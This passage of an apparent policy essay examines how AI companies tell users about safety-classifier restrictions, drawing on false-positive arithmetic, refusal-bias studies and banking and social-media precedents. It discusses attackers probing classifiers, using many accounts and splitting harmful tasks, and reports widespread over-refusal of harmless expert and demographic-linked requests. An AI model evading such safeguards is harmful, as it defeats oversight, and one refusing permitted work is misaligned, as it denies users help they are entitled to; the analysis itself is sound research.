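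Anthropic's practice partly follows the principle. In July 2026 it published a detailed list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block and allow, and which uses fall in between. It also invited researchers to report ways around the classifiers, but the list doesn't include the score at which a classifier acts or the features that raise it. An innocent engineer can learn from the list that she may write secure code but not develop exploits, which is more useful to her than the exact score.

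### Making probing slow or expensive

Companies can also make probing less rewarding without hiding that a request was flagged. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier should then receive only something harmless. Anthropic says this happened with the method Amazon reported, and that the method exposed routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. The margin burdens only people whose harmless requests fall inside it, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

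A rate limit directly restricts repeated attempts by capping how many requests an account can send in a given time. If finding a serious vulnerability takes 113,000 queries, someone limited to 1,000 a day would need almost four months. With 100 accounts, they would need just over a day. Rate limits work much better when the company can stop one person from opening many accounts, but checking identities makes the service somewhat less private and convenient for innocent users.

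A general limit also restricts people who send many ordinary requests. A limit on flagged requests alone would spare most of them. At a flag rate of 0.05 percent, someone sending 200 ordinary requests a day would trigger about one flag every ten days. But a biologist whose daily work resembles what the classifier flags might reach the limit in a morning.

Anthropic counts refused requests towards the customer's normal rate limits. Its developer guide says that when a second model answers a refused request, each attempt counts towards the limit of the model that handled it. If the second model has reached its limit, the user gets the refusal instead. A company with many false positives can therefore use up both models' limits and then lose the fallback meant to make those mistakes tolerable.

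Companies can also delay action against an account. If a company suspends an account right after a forbidden request, the attacker can tell which request caused it, but if the company waits two weeks, he has to consider everything he sent in that time. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, has long delayed its bans for cheating, which makes it harder for makers of cheating software to learn how Valve detected it. Anthropic mentions offline monitoring and analyzing patterns of misuse after the fact, but doesn't say that it delays penalties for this purpose.

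A delayed block harms an innocent user more than an immediate one. The engineer might lose her account in the middle of a project, with no memory of the request that caused it and little chance of explaining it. An attacker also keeps receiving answers during the delay, so the method suits spam better than biological weapons. But the company can delay a block without secretly giving worse answers. It can tell the engineer at once that a particular review is incomplete, and decide later whether her account needs further checks.

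Charging for refusals removes another advantage of probing, which is that failed attempts are free. Anthropic charges for refused requests involving biology, AI development and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. In other categories, it charges for a refusal only if the model has already started its reply.

Charging for blocked requests probably does little to deter a determined attacker. Anthropic's sample refusal used 412 tokens, the words and parts of words by which it bills. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that refusal would cost less than half a cent, and 113,000 like it about $470. Because the charge rises with a request's length, however suspicious or harmless the request is, an innocent biologist who attaches a 200,000-token file would pay $2 for a single mistaken block, almost 500 times what the attacker pays for each short attempt.

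If the biologist uses an automatic fallback, she pays for both the refused request and the second model's answer. Anthropic credits part of the cost of passing the conversation to the second model, but it doesn't refund the refusal. According to the guide, a refusal for extracting reasoning usually comes from a prompt that asks the model to include its thinking in the answer, for example in a log. If a developer puts that line in a template, every request that uses the template may fail and cost money until someone notices.

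The choice of biology is surprising because Anthropic launched Fable in June with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false positives. By September, Anthropic ranked biology among its most accurate categories. The August update may explain the improvement. But Anthropic still intends to block a large fraction of biology questions that could serve either good or harmful purposes. If it counts those blocks as correct, a researcher with a legitimate question can be refused without the refusal counting as a false positive.

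## How often suspicion falls on innocent users

A detector can classify nearly every conversation correctly even when most of the users it flags are innocent. Suppose an assistant has one million conversations, each with a different user, and 100 of those users are malicious. The detector flags 90 percent of the malicious users and 0.1 percent of the rest. That gives 90 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged users are malicious.

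In general, if a share p of conversations is malicious, and the detector catches a share c of these and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the malicious share of all flags is

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

With the same detector, this share depends heavily on how common attackers are.

| Malicious conversations per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 percent |
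| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8 percent |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47 percent |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90 percent |

In the original example, catching every attacker would raise the malicious share of flags only from 8 to 9 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to 47 percent. *Censorship Resistance* (2014), a paper on filtering internet traffic, gives the rule of thumb that if a filter's false-positive rate is similar to or higher than the share of traffic it is looking for, much or perhaps nearly all of what it flags will be innocent.

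With 100 attackers per million, the notice "We detected an attempt to misuse this service" would falsely accuse 11 of every 12 people who read it. The notice "An automated check limited this reply. These checks also stop many harmless requests" would be true for all 12. Even with 10,000 attackers per million, the first notice would falsely accuse one in ten of its readers.

A restriction may still be justified if the danger is great enough. But the company should choose one that the eleven innocent people can tolerate, such as a visible fallback, and it has much less reason to close their accounts.

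A second flag would make the company far more confident that a user is malicious if the detector's mistakes were independent. A second check of the 1,090 flagged users would then flag 81 of the 90 attackers again but only one of the 1,000 innocent people. But the same person's flags often have the same cause. An engineer who works on password resets will ask similar questions tomorrow, and the detector may make the same mistake about her. If the detector repeats all its mistakes, only about 8 percent of the users it flags will be malicious, however many flags the company waits for.

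### What companies have measured

A company can easily count how often a safeguard acts, but it can't count the mistakes without knowing what each user intended. Most published figures are therefore rates of refusal or fallback, which include correct interventions as well as mistaken ones.

Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Fable 5, a fallback in less than 5 percent of sessions, allows a rough estimate. If the rate were 4 percent, a million sessions would include 40,000 with a fallback. Even if 1,000 of the million were malicious and the safeguards caught them all, more than 97 percent of the fallbacks would affect innocent users.

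The refusal rate for Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers is much lower, at 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on real traffic in the first week after deployment. At that rate, the classifiers refuse 500 requests per million, so if 100 of the million were malicious, at most a fifth of the refusals were correct. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to checking in two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens every exchange, and only those it flags go to a stronger classifier. An innocent request is therefore refused only if both stages wrongly flag it.

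Anthropic's August 2026 account of its biology classifiers gives a better idea of how many earlier flags were unnecessary. In Anthropic's tests, an update cut Fable's biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, which means that two months after launch Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer most of the requests those fallbacks had stopped. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should allow, describing harmless uses in more detail, and had retrained it after consulting internal and outside experts. Fable could now help far more often with lab results, symptoms and coursework.

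Many of the remaining fallbacks probably affect innocent people too. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone doing similar work today would have to ask about toxins, and Fable still routes those questions to a weaker model.

Safeguards interrupt experts much more often than other users, a difference that average rates obscure. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers on harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of questions from a general knowledge test and 26 percent from a much harder, expert-level one. If the mistakes were independent, someone asking ten questions would have a 14 percent chance of at least one flag at the easier level and a 95 percent chance at the harder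 level. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. In cybersecurity, Anthropic still tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates, even though the model can assist with routine work.

Notices to experts should be worded for people who may see them often. The security engineer may see one every day, so a phrase suited to rare events, such as "unusual activity", would be wrong for her. Knowing in advance which model to use would help her more.

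### How much does a block prove?

Tests with known harmful and harmless requests can measure how well a flag separates them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models. Anthropic's classifier cut off Claude Opus 5's replies to 517 of the 5,914 prompts labelled harmless, about 9 percent. Most of these test sets collect harmless questions that look dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower.

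The classifier blocked 17.4 percent of one set of harmless prompts and 16.3 percent of one set of harmful prompts, so a block was no evidence that a prompt came from the harmful set. Opus 5 itself refused 6.2 percent of the harmless prompts and 80.8 percent of the harmful ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, which covers only a few subjects, such as cybersecurity, while the harmful prompts cover many others. But a product that showed the same message for a classifier block and a refusal by the model would hide the fact that the model's refusal is much stronger evidence of a harmful prompt.

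Models from the same company also differ widely in how often they refuse. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening biological sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of toxins and 38 percent of harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of toxins and 7 percent of harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. If one sequence in a thousand were a toxin, about 1 percent of Opus 4.8's refusals and about 0.2 percent of Sonnet 5's would involve a toxin.

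### Text the user never wrote

A classifier can correctly flag a text even when the user has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, so someone who asks for a summary of her inbox may trigger a safeguard because of an email a stranger sent her.

The risk of a false flag rises with the amount of text an assistant reads. If each document has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly setting off a classifier, and the mistakes are independent, an assistant that reads 50 documents has about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag. After 1,000 documents, the chance is about 63 percent. People who have an assistant search the web or work through a large archive could come under suspicion more often than people who only chat, even if they type the same words.

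Saved memories can cause repeated false flags, because a product may add the same memory to many conversations. If a novelist's saved memory mentions a plot about a poisoner, it could trigger the same classifier each time. A company that counts flags per account would then see an apparent pattern of suspicious behavior caused by one sentence about a novel. The company could count flags from the same text only once, and ignore text from outside sources unless the user asks the model to act on it.

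The notice also needs to allow for cases where someone else's text, such as a stranger's email, triggers the suspicion. "Your request was unsafe" would blame the user for that text, so a better wording is "Something the assistant read set off a safety check", which would be accurate whoever wrote it.

The account trust signals that Anthropic considers could reduce such mistakes, because a flag is more likely to be correct when attackers are more common among similar accounts. But Anthropic doesn't name the signals. If newcomers or people in certain countries are less likely to have them, innocent users in those groups will face more restrictions.

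### Does it matter who seems to be asking?

Models can also respond to personal details in the conversation. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, many of them after a short introduction from an invented user. The introductions mentioned details such as age, gender, ethnicity, politics or a favorite football team. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused after some introductions and not others, so the differences in refusal rates are larger than they would be in ordinary use.

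The user's politics strongly affected how often GPT-3.5 refused. It refused to argue for conservative positions 76 percent of the time for liberal users and 44 percent for conservative users. It refused to argue for liberal positions 68 percent of the time for conservative users and 40 percent for liberal users. This looks more like agreement with the user's views than suspicion of the user.

Refusals of requests for dangerous or illegal information are closer to suspicion. The model refused these requests more often for younger, female and Asian-American users, and more often for fans of the Los Angeles Chargers than for fans of most other teams. However, two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates. Some of the apparent effect of identity may therefore come from other details in the introductions, since there were only five per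 group.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and later tests mostly used small open models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two of them to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user introduced himself as a Black man than when he introduced himself as a white man. The other model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused.

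Haq and Saldías found that the gap almost disappeared when the prompt suggested the user's identity through dialect, and concluded that dialect gets around safety filters. A simpler explanation is that the dialect prompts also left out the introduction. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies after the Black user's introduction, compared with 116 to the prompt in African American English and 95 to a prompt in standard English, neither of which had an introduction.

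Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so the introduction may have caused confusion more than suspicion. The Black user still had to try again more often, and he could not have learned from the replies that his introduction was the cause.

Other small models show similar gaps. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6 percent of political questions from users with a conservative profile, 1.6 times the rate for liberal ones. The gap between racial groups was 17 percentage points, wider than the 13-point gap for ideology.

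Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argue in *No for Some, Yes for Others* that earlier work overestimated such effects. They told 16 open models to adopt various identities, for example to answer as a Muslim, and gave them three harmless classification tasks. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the identity did. Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of requests to rate how offensive a text was, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent. But Gemma 2 9B refused far more often than the older Gemma 7B. Because the models took on the identities themselves, the results are weak evidence of how they would treat a Muslim user.

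None of these tests covers a leading commercial assistant of 2026, or a safeguard that can see an account's history. But they show why an individual can't detect unequal treatment alone. The Black user in the Gemma experiment would have to know how the model responded to the white user. A company can detect unequal treatment by sending the same requests under different profiles. Outside researchers can do this too, but they can only count restrictions they can see.

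### Does one refusal lead to another?

An assistant that has refused one request from an innocent user may also be more cautious about the next. Jordan tested this in August 2026 on nine commercial models, using 60 mostly harmless but awkward questions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Each model got each question ten times on its own and ten times after an unrelated, extreme request that it would normally refuse.

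The earlier request made five models less willing to answer, by 12 to 31 percentage points. It made Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing and had no clear effect on the other two. Willingness also fell when Jordan started with an ordinary question, such as what services advertising agencies offer, so the five drops are not clear evidence that suspicion spread from one subject to another.

| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after an ordinary question | Answered after an unrelated refusal |
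|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59 percent | 41 percent | 35 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 percent | 11 percent | 44 percent |

For Haiku and Gemini, the refusal did no more damage than a question about advertising services, so most of the apparent suspicion may come from having any earlier exchange. The experiment can't settle this, because the advertising question was on the same topic as the later question and the refused request was not.

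A smaller experiment gives better evidence that refusals carry over. Jordan took borderline requests from the public test sets, which each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. An ordinary first question did not make the models less willing to answer, but an earlier refusal did, by about 6 to 28 percentage points in the five models with at least 30 requests each. Opus 5, which had become more willing to answer the awkward questions, became about 17 points less willing to answer these requests. Each request ran only once in each condition, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

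If this result holds, an earlier refusal affects the assistant's next response most when the new request already looks slightly dangerous. The man who threatened his neighbor's dog would probably still get help with a spreadsheet, but he could get a worse answer to his question about toxic plants.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) studied what an innocent user can do after sending an alarming first message. They wrote harmless purposes for 398 requests that looked harmful, and ran 5,970 simulated conversations with 14 models. In one, the user asked how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later explained that it was for a marketing course. For each purpose, the researchers listed useful, safe information and measured how much of it the model supplied.

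The first replies supplied 11 to 38 percent of the checklist, depending on the model. When the user explained the purpose, the total rose to 37 to 75 percent by the end of the conversation, compared with only 15 to 50 percent without an explanation. Explaining the purpose raised the usefulness of the next reply by 16 percentage points over the model's average, while protesting the refusal lowered it by 7.

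Replies were even less useful after "I see, okay" or "Hmm, let me think". Zheng and colleagues interpret this as greater suspicion of users who hesitate, but the replies may have been less useful because those messages asked for nothing. The drop after a protest is more worrying, because protesting is a natural response when a user doesn't know why she was refused. A notice asking her to explain the purpose of her request would direct her to the response that works best.

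The same explanation also got some models to give harmful answers. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 8 percent after the first message to 12 percent by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9 to 65 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake, so the explanations may not account for the whole increase. But a company whose model behaves like Qwen's has good reason not to invite explanations until it has fixed the model.

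### Judging the request instead of the person

A company could avoid much of this suspicion by ignoring what it thinks the user intends. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical content. They rate five things:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm it could do if the user were an attacker
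- how much technical skill it would supply
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

*Same Request, Different Outcome*, the security company Irregular's summary of its own work, describes two prompts that ask for the same actions, including collecting secret credentials and deleting the logs of who did what. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other, though the prompts differed only in the purpose the user gave. Under the proposal, both users would get the same answer. Experts rated the possible harm as moderate and the benefit to defenders as limited, so a strict policy would refuse both.

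If the assistant refused the request for every user, the notice would be much simpler. The assistant could truthfully say "This assistant does not do this for anyone" without accusing anybody. The user's race, football team and earlier questions would be irrelevant, so there would be no personal trigger to hide. An attacker would learn a rule that the company could publish anyway.

Innocent users could also continue without defending themselves. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models had refused each original request at least some of the time, but they consistently answered 263 of the new versions. This suggests that what an answer would provide already strongly affects whether models refuse, although the original requests came from the harmless and controversial test sets, not the clearly harmful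 ones.

But treating everyone alike could mean refusing more innocent people. If experts decided that a complete review of password-reset code carried moderate risk, the strict policy would deny it to every engineer, including those a model would now trust. A company could make exceptions for people who prove their profession, as Anthropic does for life science organizations in its Life Sciences Verification Program. Access would again depend on who is asking, but people would know that they were applying and what they had to show.

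Experts produce the ratings by reading each prompt, so a real product would need a classifier to imitate them, and that classifier would make its own mistakes. Rating how often legitimate users make a given request could also count against people with unusual jobs. Irregular treats that rating as a weak signal and warns against equating rare requests with malicious ones.

The case of the man and the dog is harder for the proposal. A list of toxic border plants does little harm and helps many pet owners, so a policy based only on content would give him the full list minutes after his threat. He could find the same list in a gardening book, so the loss of safety is small. But OpenAI would have to drop its rule against helping someone who has announced a crime, or keep it as an exception that again depends on judging his intentions.

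The proposal's most serious failure is that it can miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Irregular acknowledges that its framework has this weakness because it judges each prompt alone, and says that attackers used this tactic in a real incident known as GTG-1002. To catch them, a company has to connect requests across a conversation or an account. It must then infer what a person is planning again, and since few people who send such a series of requests are attackers, many of the users it suspects will be innocent.

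## What banks and payment firms tell suspected customers

Banks, like AI companies, have to act on suspicious patterns that often have an innocent explanation. What they tell the customer depends on the kind of suspicion. Businesses that take cards often hide why a payment failed, and money-laundering law makes it a crime to reveal certain reports, but US credit law requires lenders to explain why they refused credit.

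### Declined cards

Suppose the security engineer is abroad and tries to buy a train ticket online. Her bank suspects that someone has stolen her card and declines the payment. The ticket site shows only that the card didn't work.

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, publishes its decline codes with advice on what the business should do next.

| Why the payment failed | What the customer should learn |
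|---|---|
| The security code is wrong | Try again with the correct code |
| The card has expired | Use another card |
| The bank wants proof of identity | Confirm the payment and try again |
| Stripe suspects fraud | Only a generic decline |
| Someone has reported the card stolen | Only a generic decline |
| The business has put the customer's details on a block list | Only a generic decline |

Stripe advises businesses to be specific with customers about honest mistakes but vague about suspected fraud. The main reason is card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers in online shops to see which still work. At the peak of a wave in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?* warns that even a failed payment can confirm that a card is real if the error message gives a specific reason. J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?* advises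 businesses not to give clues that help an attacker change one detail and retry.

A vague error message can make card details much harder to guess. Suppose a thief lacks two details of a card, one with 60 possible values and the other with 1,000. If the message identifies the wrong detail, he can guess them one at a time, in at most 1,060 attempts. If it doesn't, he has to get both right at once and may need as many as 60,000. Secrecy protects much more here than in the earlier example of the twelve phrases, where an attacker needed only a few extra attempts.

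Stripe gives up some of this protection by letting businesses tell a customer that her security code is wrong, presumably because so many honest customers mistype it. Stripe also limits how often anyone can try. New limits of this kind stopped nearly 40 million card tests in 2022.

The engineer who gets the vague message can phone her bank to learn more. Stripe's *Card declines* explains that banks discuss the details only with the cardholder, who can clear a suspicion of fraud by confirming her identity. Because the thief and the customer are different people, the bank can tell the customer the reason without telling the thief. An AI company usually can't do this, because the person it suspects is the account holder. The exception is when it thinks someone has taken over the account.

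Even in payments, a vague message can send people to the wrong place. The generic code also covers payments that Stripe's own fraud system has blocked, but the standard advice is to contact the bank, which may know nothing about the block. A message that withholds the reason should at least direct the customer to someone who can find out what it was.

### Reports that banks must keep secret

The secrecy rules are strictest for suspected money laundering. Under section 333A of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people in regulated businesses, such as banks and many law firms, commit the crime of *tipping off* if they reveal that a suspicion has been reported, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, when this is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

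Section 333D, *Other permitted disclosures etc*, limits the offence. Someone who neither knows nor suspects that the disclosure would do such harm isn't guilty. A lawyer may warn a client in order to talk him out of a crime. A bank may also tell a customer when someone applies to a court to extend the moratorium, the period during which the authorities can hold up a suspicious transaction, but it may say only what is needed to tell him about the application.

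The Court of Appeal's *R v William Osmond* (2026) shows what the law is meant to prevent. In June 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office phoned Osmond, a solicitor, about £4 million that had passed through his firm towards buying a property in Mayfair. Osmond phoned the client behind the money the next day and flew to Malta the following week to discuss it with him. A jury convicted Osmond of tipping off and of forging a letter for the investigators, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence.

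The court refused him permission to appeal. It considered that telling a target about an investigation is inherently likely to harm the investigation, because the target may destroy evidence or flee. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the target did either. The prosecutors accepted, however, that a disclosure must tell the recipient something he doesn't already know. The wider investigation was public, but the client hadn't known that it covered the Mayfair purchase. Similarly, an assistant's notice of suspicion reveals little when it comes with an obvious refusal.

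The US federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires a bank to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days of detecting them. The bank may not reveal the report or anything that would show that it exists, but the ban doesn't cover the underlying facts.

A US bank may tell a customer that it has restricted or closed an account because of suspected fraud, according to the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, issued in September 2026 by the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC. The bank may also discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions and ask what they were for. It may do all this even if a sensible customer could guess that it has filed a report. The agencies say the report itself is kept secret because disclosure could alert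 suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file reports.

A US bank may write "We are closing your account because we suspect that these three transfers were fraudulent," but not "We have reported you to the authorities." The bank may disclose both the restriction and the reason for it, whereas under the middle position on assistants, the company announces the restriction but hides the reason.

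Banks don't have to use this freedom. *Regulators Clarify*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reads the statement as encouragement to explain more, while *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (Pratt, 2026) argues that explanations should be compulsory. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports the case of Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who is suing Bank of America. Horn says that the bank closed his business account with about $50,000 in it and that he was still trying to recover the money 18 months later. This is only one side of a dispute, but it shows how much a customer can lose when a restriction cuts off access to their money.

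Secrecy also affects how a firm treats the customer after a report. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* tells solicitors to consider whether and how to change the way they deal with the client, to avoid tipping him off. An assistant that became terse or evasive could give away a suspicion in the same way. To keep the suspicion secret, it would have to go on answering as before, which defeats the purpose of a defensive state if the answers are dangerous. An AI company can secretly monitor an account much more easily than it can secretly restrict one.

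### When a lender must give reasons

If the engineer applies for a loan in the US and the lender turns her down, Regulation B gives her a right to specific reasons. The lender can include them in the refusal or tell her that she may request them within 60 days, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* It can't just say that she failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the requirement is meant to make lending decisions more transparent and protect applicants against discrimination.

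The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, describes ways to find the reasons for rejecting an application that a computer has scored. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for income, 30 for time in their current job and 20 for payment history, and the engineer got 36, 12 and 19. She fell short by 4, 18 and 1 points, so the lender should list time in her job as the first reason. A company could use a similar method to find which part of a conversation contributed most to a classifier's score.

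A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of employment" without revealing how many years would have been enough. But it must name the factors it actually used, even if their connection to repaying a loan isn't obvious. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. An AI company could be just as accurate without naming the trigger. Its notice can be short, but it shouldn't blame heavy traffic for a switch that a safeguard caused.

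Naming the trigger is riskier for an assistant than for a lender, because an attacker can delete the sentence that made the assistant suspicious. Loan applicants can sometimes make themselves look better without becoming a better risk, as in the strategic classification example of opening unnecessary credit cards, but many of the things lenders look at are hard to fake. An applicant can't add five years to her employment by rewording the application, and the lender can check what she writes.

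Regulation B generally doesn't require this kind of explanation when a bank declines a single purchase on an existing card. A bank might therefore have to give the engineer reasons for refusing her a loan, but not for declining her card when she buys a train ticket. A loan refusal can affect her for years, while she can often clear a declined payment with a phone call. Similarly, the case for giving detailed reasons is much stronger when an AI company closes an account than when it blocks one reply.

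### Can a company refuse to explain because its method is secret?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too low. She used her rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask how the assessment worked. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

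Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarizes the duty as explaining the procedure and principles, not disclosing the algorithm. Most people would learn nothing from a complicated formula. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say, "You would have passed with €300 more income a month."

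The equivalent message from an assistant would tell an attacker how to get his request through. Under the ruling, a company that can claim a trade secret may not have to send such a message, but it can't decide that alone. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see.

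This procedure would suit assistants well. If the engineer appeals against a restriction, an independent reviewer could see the trigger and her explanation without showing her the trigger. She would still be less able to respond than if she saw it herself, but someone outside the company would also judge whether the secrecy was justified.

The GDPR's right to an explanation concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. One incomplete answer about border plants would probably not qualify, but an automatic ban from an account that someone needs for work is more likely to.

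### Notice before a bank closes an account

The UK has recently strengthened the rights of customers whose banks want to end their contracts. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a provider must give 90 days' notice instead of two months', and its reasons must be detailed and specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, adds that the provider must tell customers about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms.

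These rights cover only open-ended contracts that began on or after April 28, 2026, so someone who opened an account in 2020 doesn't have them. FIN.'s *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed* notes that the 90-day period has exceptions. TLT's *UK strengthen protections against debanking* adds that providers can agree with corporate customers not to apply the rules. Tipping off is also still an offence, so a bank that has reported a customer for money laundering has to be careful about what it writes.

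Customers are therefore most likely to get a full explanation when the bank doesn't suspect them of a serious crime. It is too early to know whether the explanations help, since every contract under the new rules is less than a year old.

### Asking for proof instead of refusing

A bank that doubts a payment can ask for more proof instead of immediately approving or refusing it. Payment firms call this step-up verification. For online card payments, the usual method is 3D Secure, in which the buyer confirms the purchase with her bank, for instance in its app. If the engineer's bank requires this, Stripe's checkout usually asks her to confirm and then lets her try again.

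A thief sees the same verification request as the customer but can do little with it without her phone, so the bank can be open about the check. As with a cipher built on Kerckhoffs's principle, security depends on something the customer holds rather than on hiding how the system works.

Some evidence suggests that visible checks can reduce fraud with little effect on payment approvals. Stripe says that 3D Secure can reduce declines in countries that support it, but gives no figure. Redo's *Card testing fraud*, a guide for online shops, cites a Stripe result for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Adding them for everyone who used Stripe's standard checkout reportedly cut card testing by 80 percent and changed authorization rates by less than 0.02 percentage points, or fewer than 200 approvals per million payments.

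That figure may miss many of the lost customers. The authorization rate is the share of submitted payments that banks approve, and someone who gives up on a puzzle never submits a payment. To see how many people the check drove away, a shop would need to compare completed purchases with and without it. The result also comes from the company that supplies the check.

A business can spare most customers an extra check by requiring it only when something looks unusual. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* suggests letting the first payment from an internet address through, then, for the next several hours, requiring a CAPTCHA for further attempts from that address, so a customer who makes only one payment never sees it.

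An assistant could copy the bank's timing more easily than its method of proof. The bank wants to know whether the buyer is the cardholder, and a confirmation from the cardholder's phone is good evidence of that. The assistant usually wants to know what the user intends, which no app can confirm. A CAPTCHA would slow down automated probing in a chat window, but it wouldn't stop a patient person, and it would be useless in the API, where legitimate customers also send requests by program.

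Identity checks can still help in narrower ways, by making it harder to open many accounts or by confirming a user's profession, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programs. A better check for the engineer might be proof that she controls the system she wants to test. Website owners already prove this to other services by placing a code on their site. An attacker would find this difficult to do on someone else's system, however plausible his explanation.

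### Which practices suit an assistant?

Secrecy rules in money-laundering law exist mainly to protect investigations, but most of the time when a classifier's high score makes an assistant withhold an answer, nobody contacts the police. OpenAI refers some severe threats to the police after human review, and warning the user then could let him destroy evidence or act sooner. But the US banking rule suggests that the company can keep the referral secret without hiding that it has restricted the user. The assistant can tell the man who threatened his neighbor's dog that it won't help him with poisons, whether or not anyone has reported him.

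Banks also worry that a suspect will move his money before anyone can freeze it. An assistant can tell a user that it is withholding a dangerous answer without running this risk, because he doesn't have the answer. The closest equivalent is an organized group with many accounts. If the company tells the group that it is watching one account, the group may abandon the others or change how it uses them before the company has connected them. This is a good reason to delay a notice about monitoring while someone is investigating the group, but it wouldn't justify hiding from the engineer that an answer is incomplete.

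A customer whose payment is declined knows that it failed, even if the bank doesn't say why. Generic declines are therefore a precedent for an assistant that refuses without giving a reason, but not for one that secretly gives worse answers. The banking equivalent of that would be to show a transfer as complete but send only half the money, leaving the customer to learn of the shortfall from the recipient. Banks do sometimes report a customer while his account keeps working normally, which is a precedent for monitoring a user who still gets full answers.

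How easily the customer can go elsewhere also varies. The engineer can try another card or another assistant within a minute, if she knows she needs one. Losing a bank account is usually much worse, and losing an AI account can be serious for a firm that has built its product on one model.

Such a firm could reasonably expect some notice before the company closes its account. Ninety days of unrestricted access would be absurd for a customer suspected of making a weapon, but the company could block the dangerous subjects immediately and leave the rest of the account open long enough for the customer to save its data and switch providers.

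## Whether notice and appeal correct mistakes

Social media companies have the largest record of what happens when people learn of a restriction and contest it. Several have also tried shadow banning, which means showing an account's posts to few people or none without telling its owner. It suits spam, because a spammer who doesn't know his account is useless will keep using it instead of opening another.

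### From hidden to open restrictions

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, used shadow bans on spammers and on ordinary people who broke its rules. In 2015 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that real users would never be shadowbanned. That November, the company introduced suspensions that users were told about and could appeal. It kept shadow bans for spam programs.

A person who gets no replies for a week may log out, look for his posts and find them missing. If he doesn't know which rule he broke, he may break it again from a new account. Secretly hiding posts works for longer against a simple spam program, because it doesn't check whether they are visible. AI companies can't directly copy the approach of notifying people but not programs, because many of their honest customers also send requests through programs.

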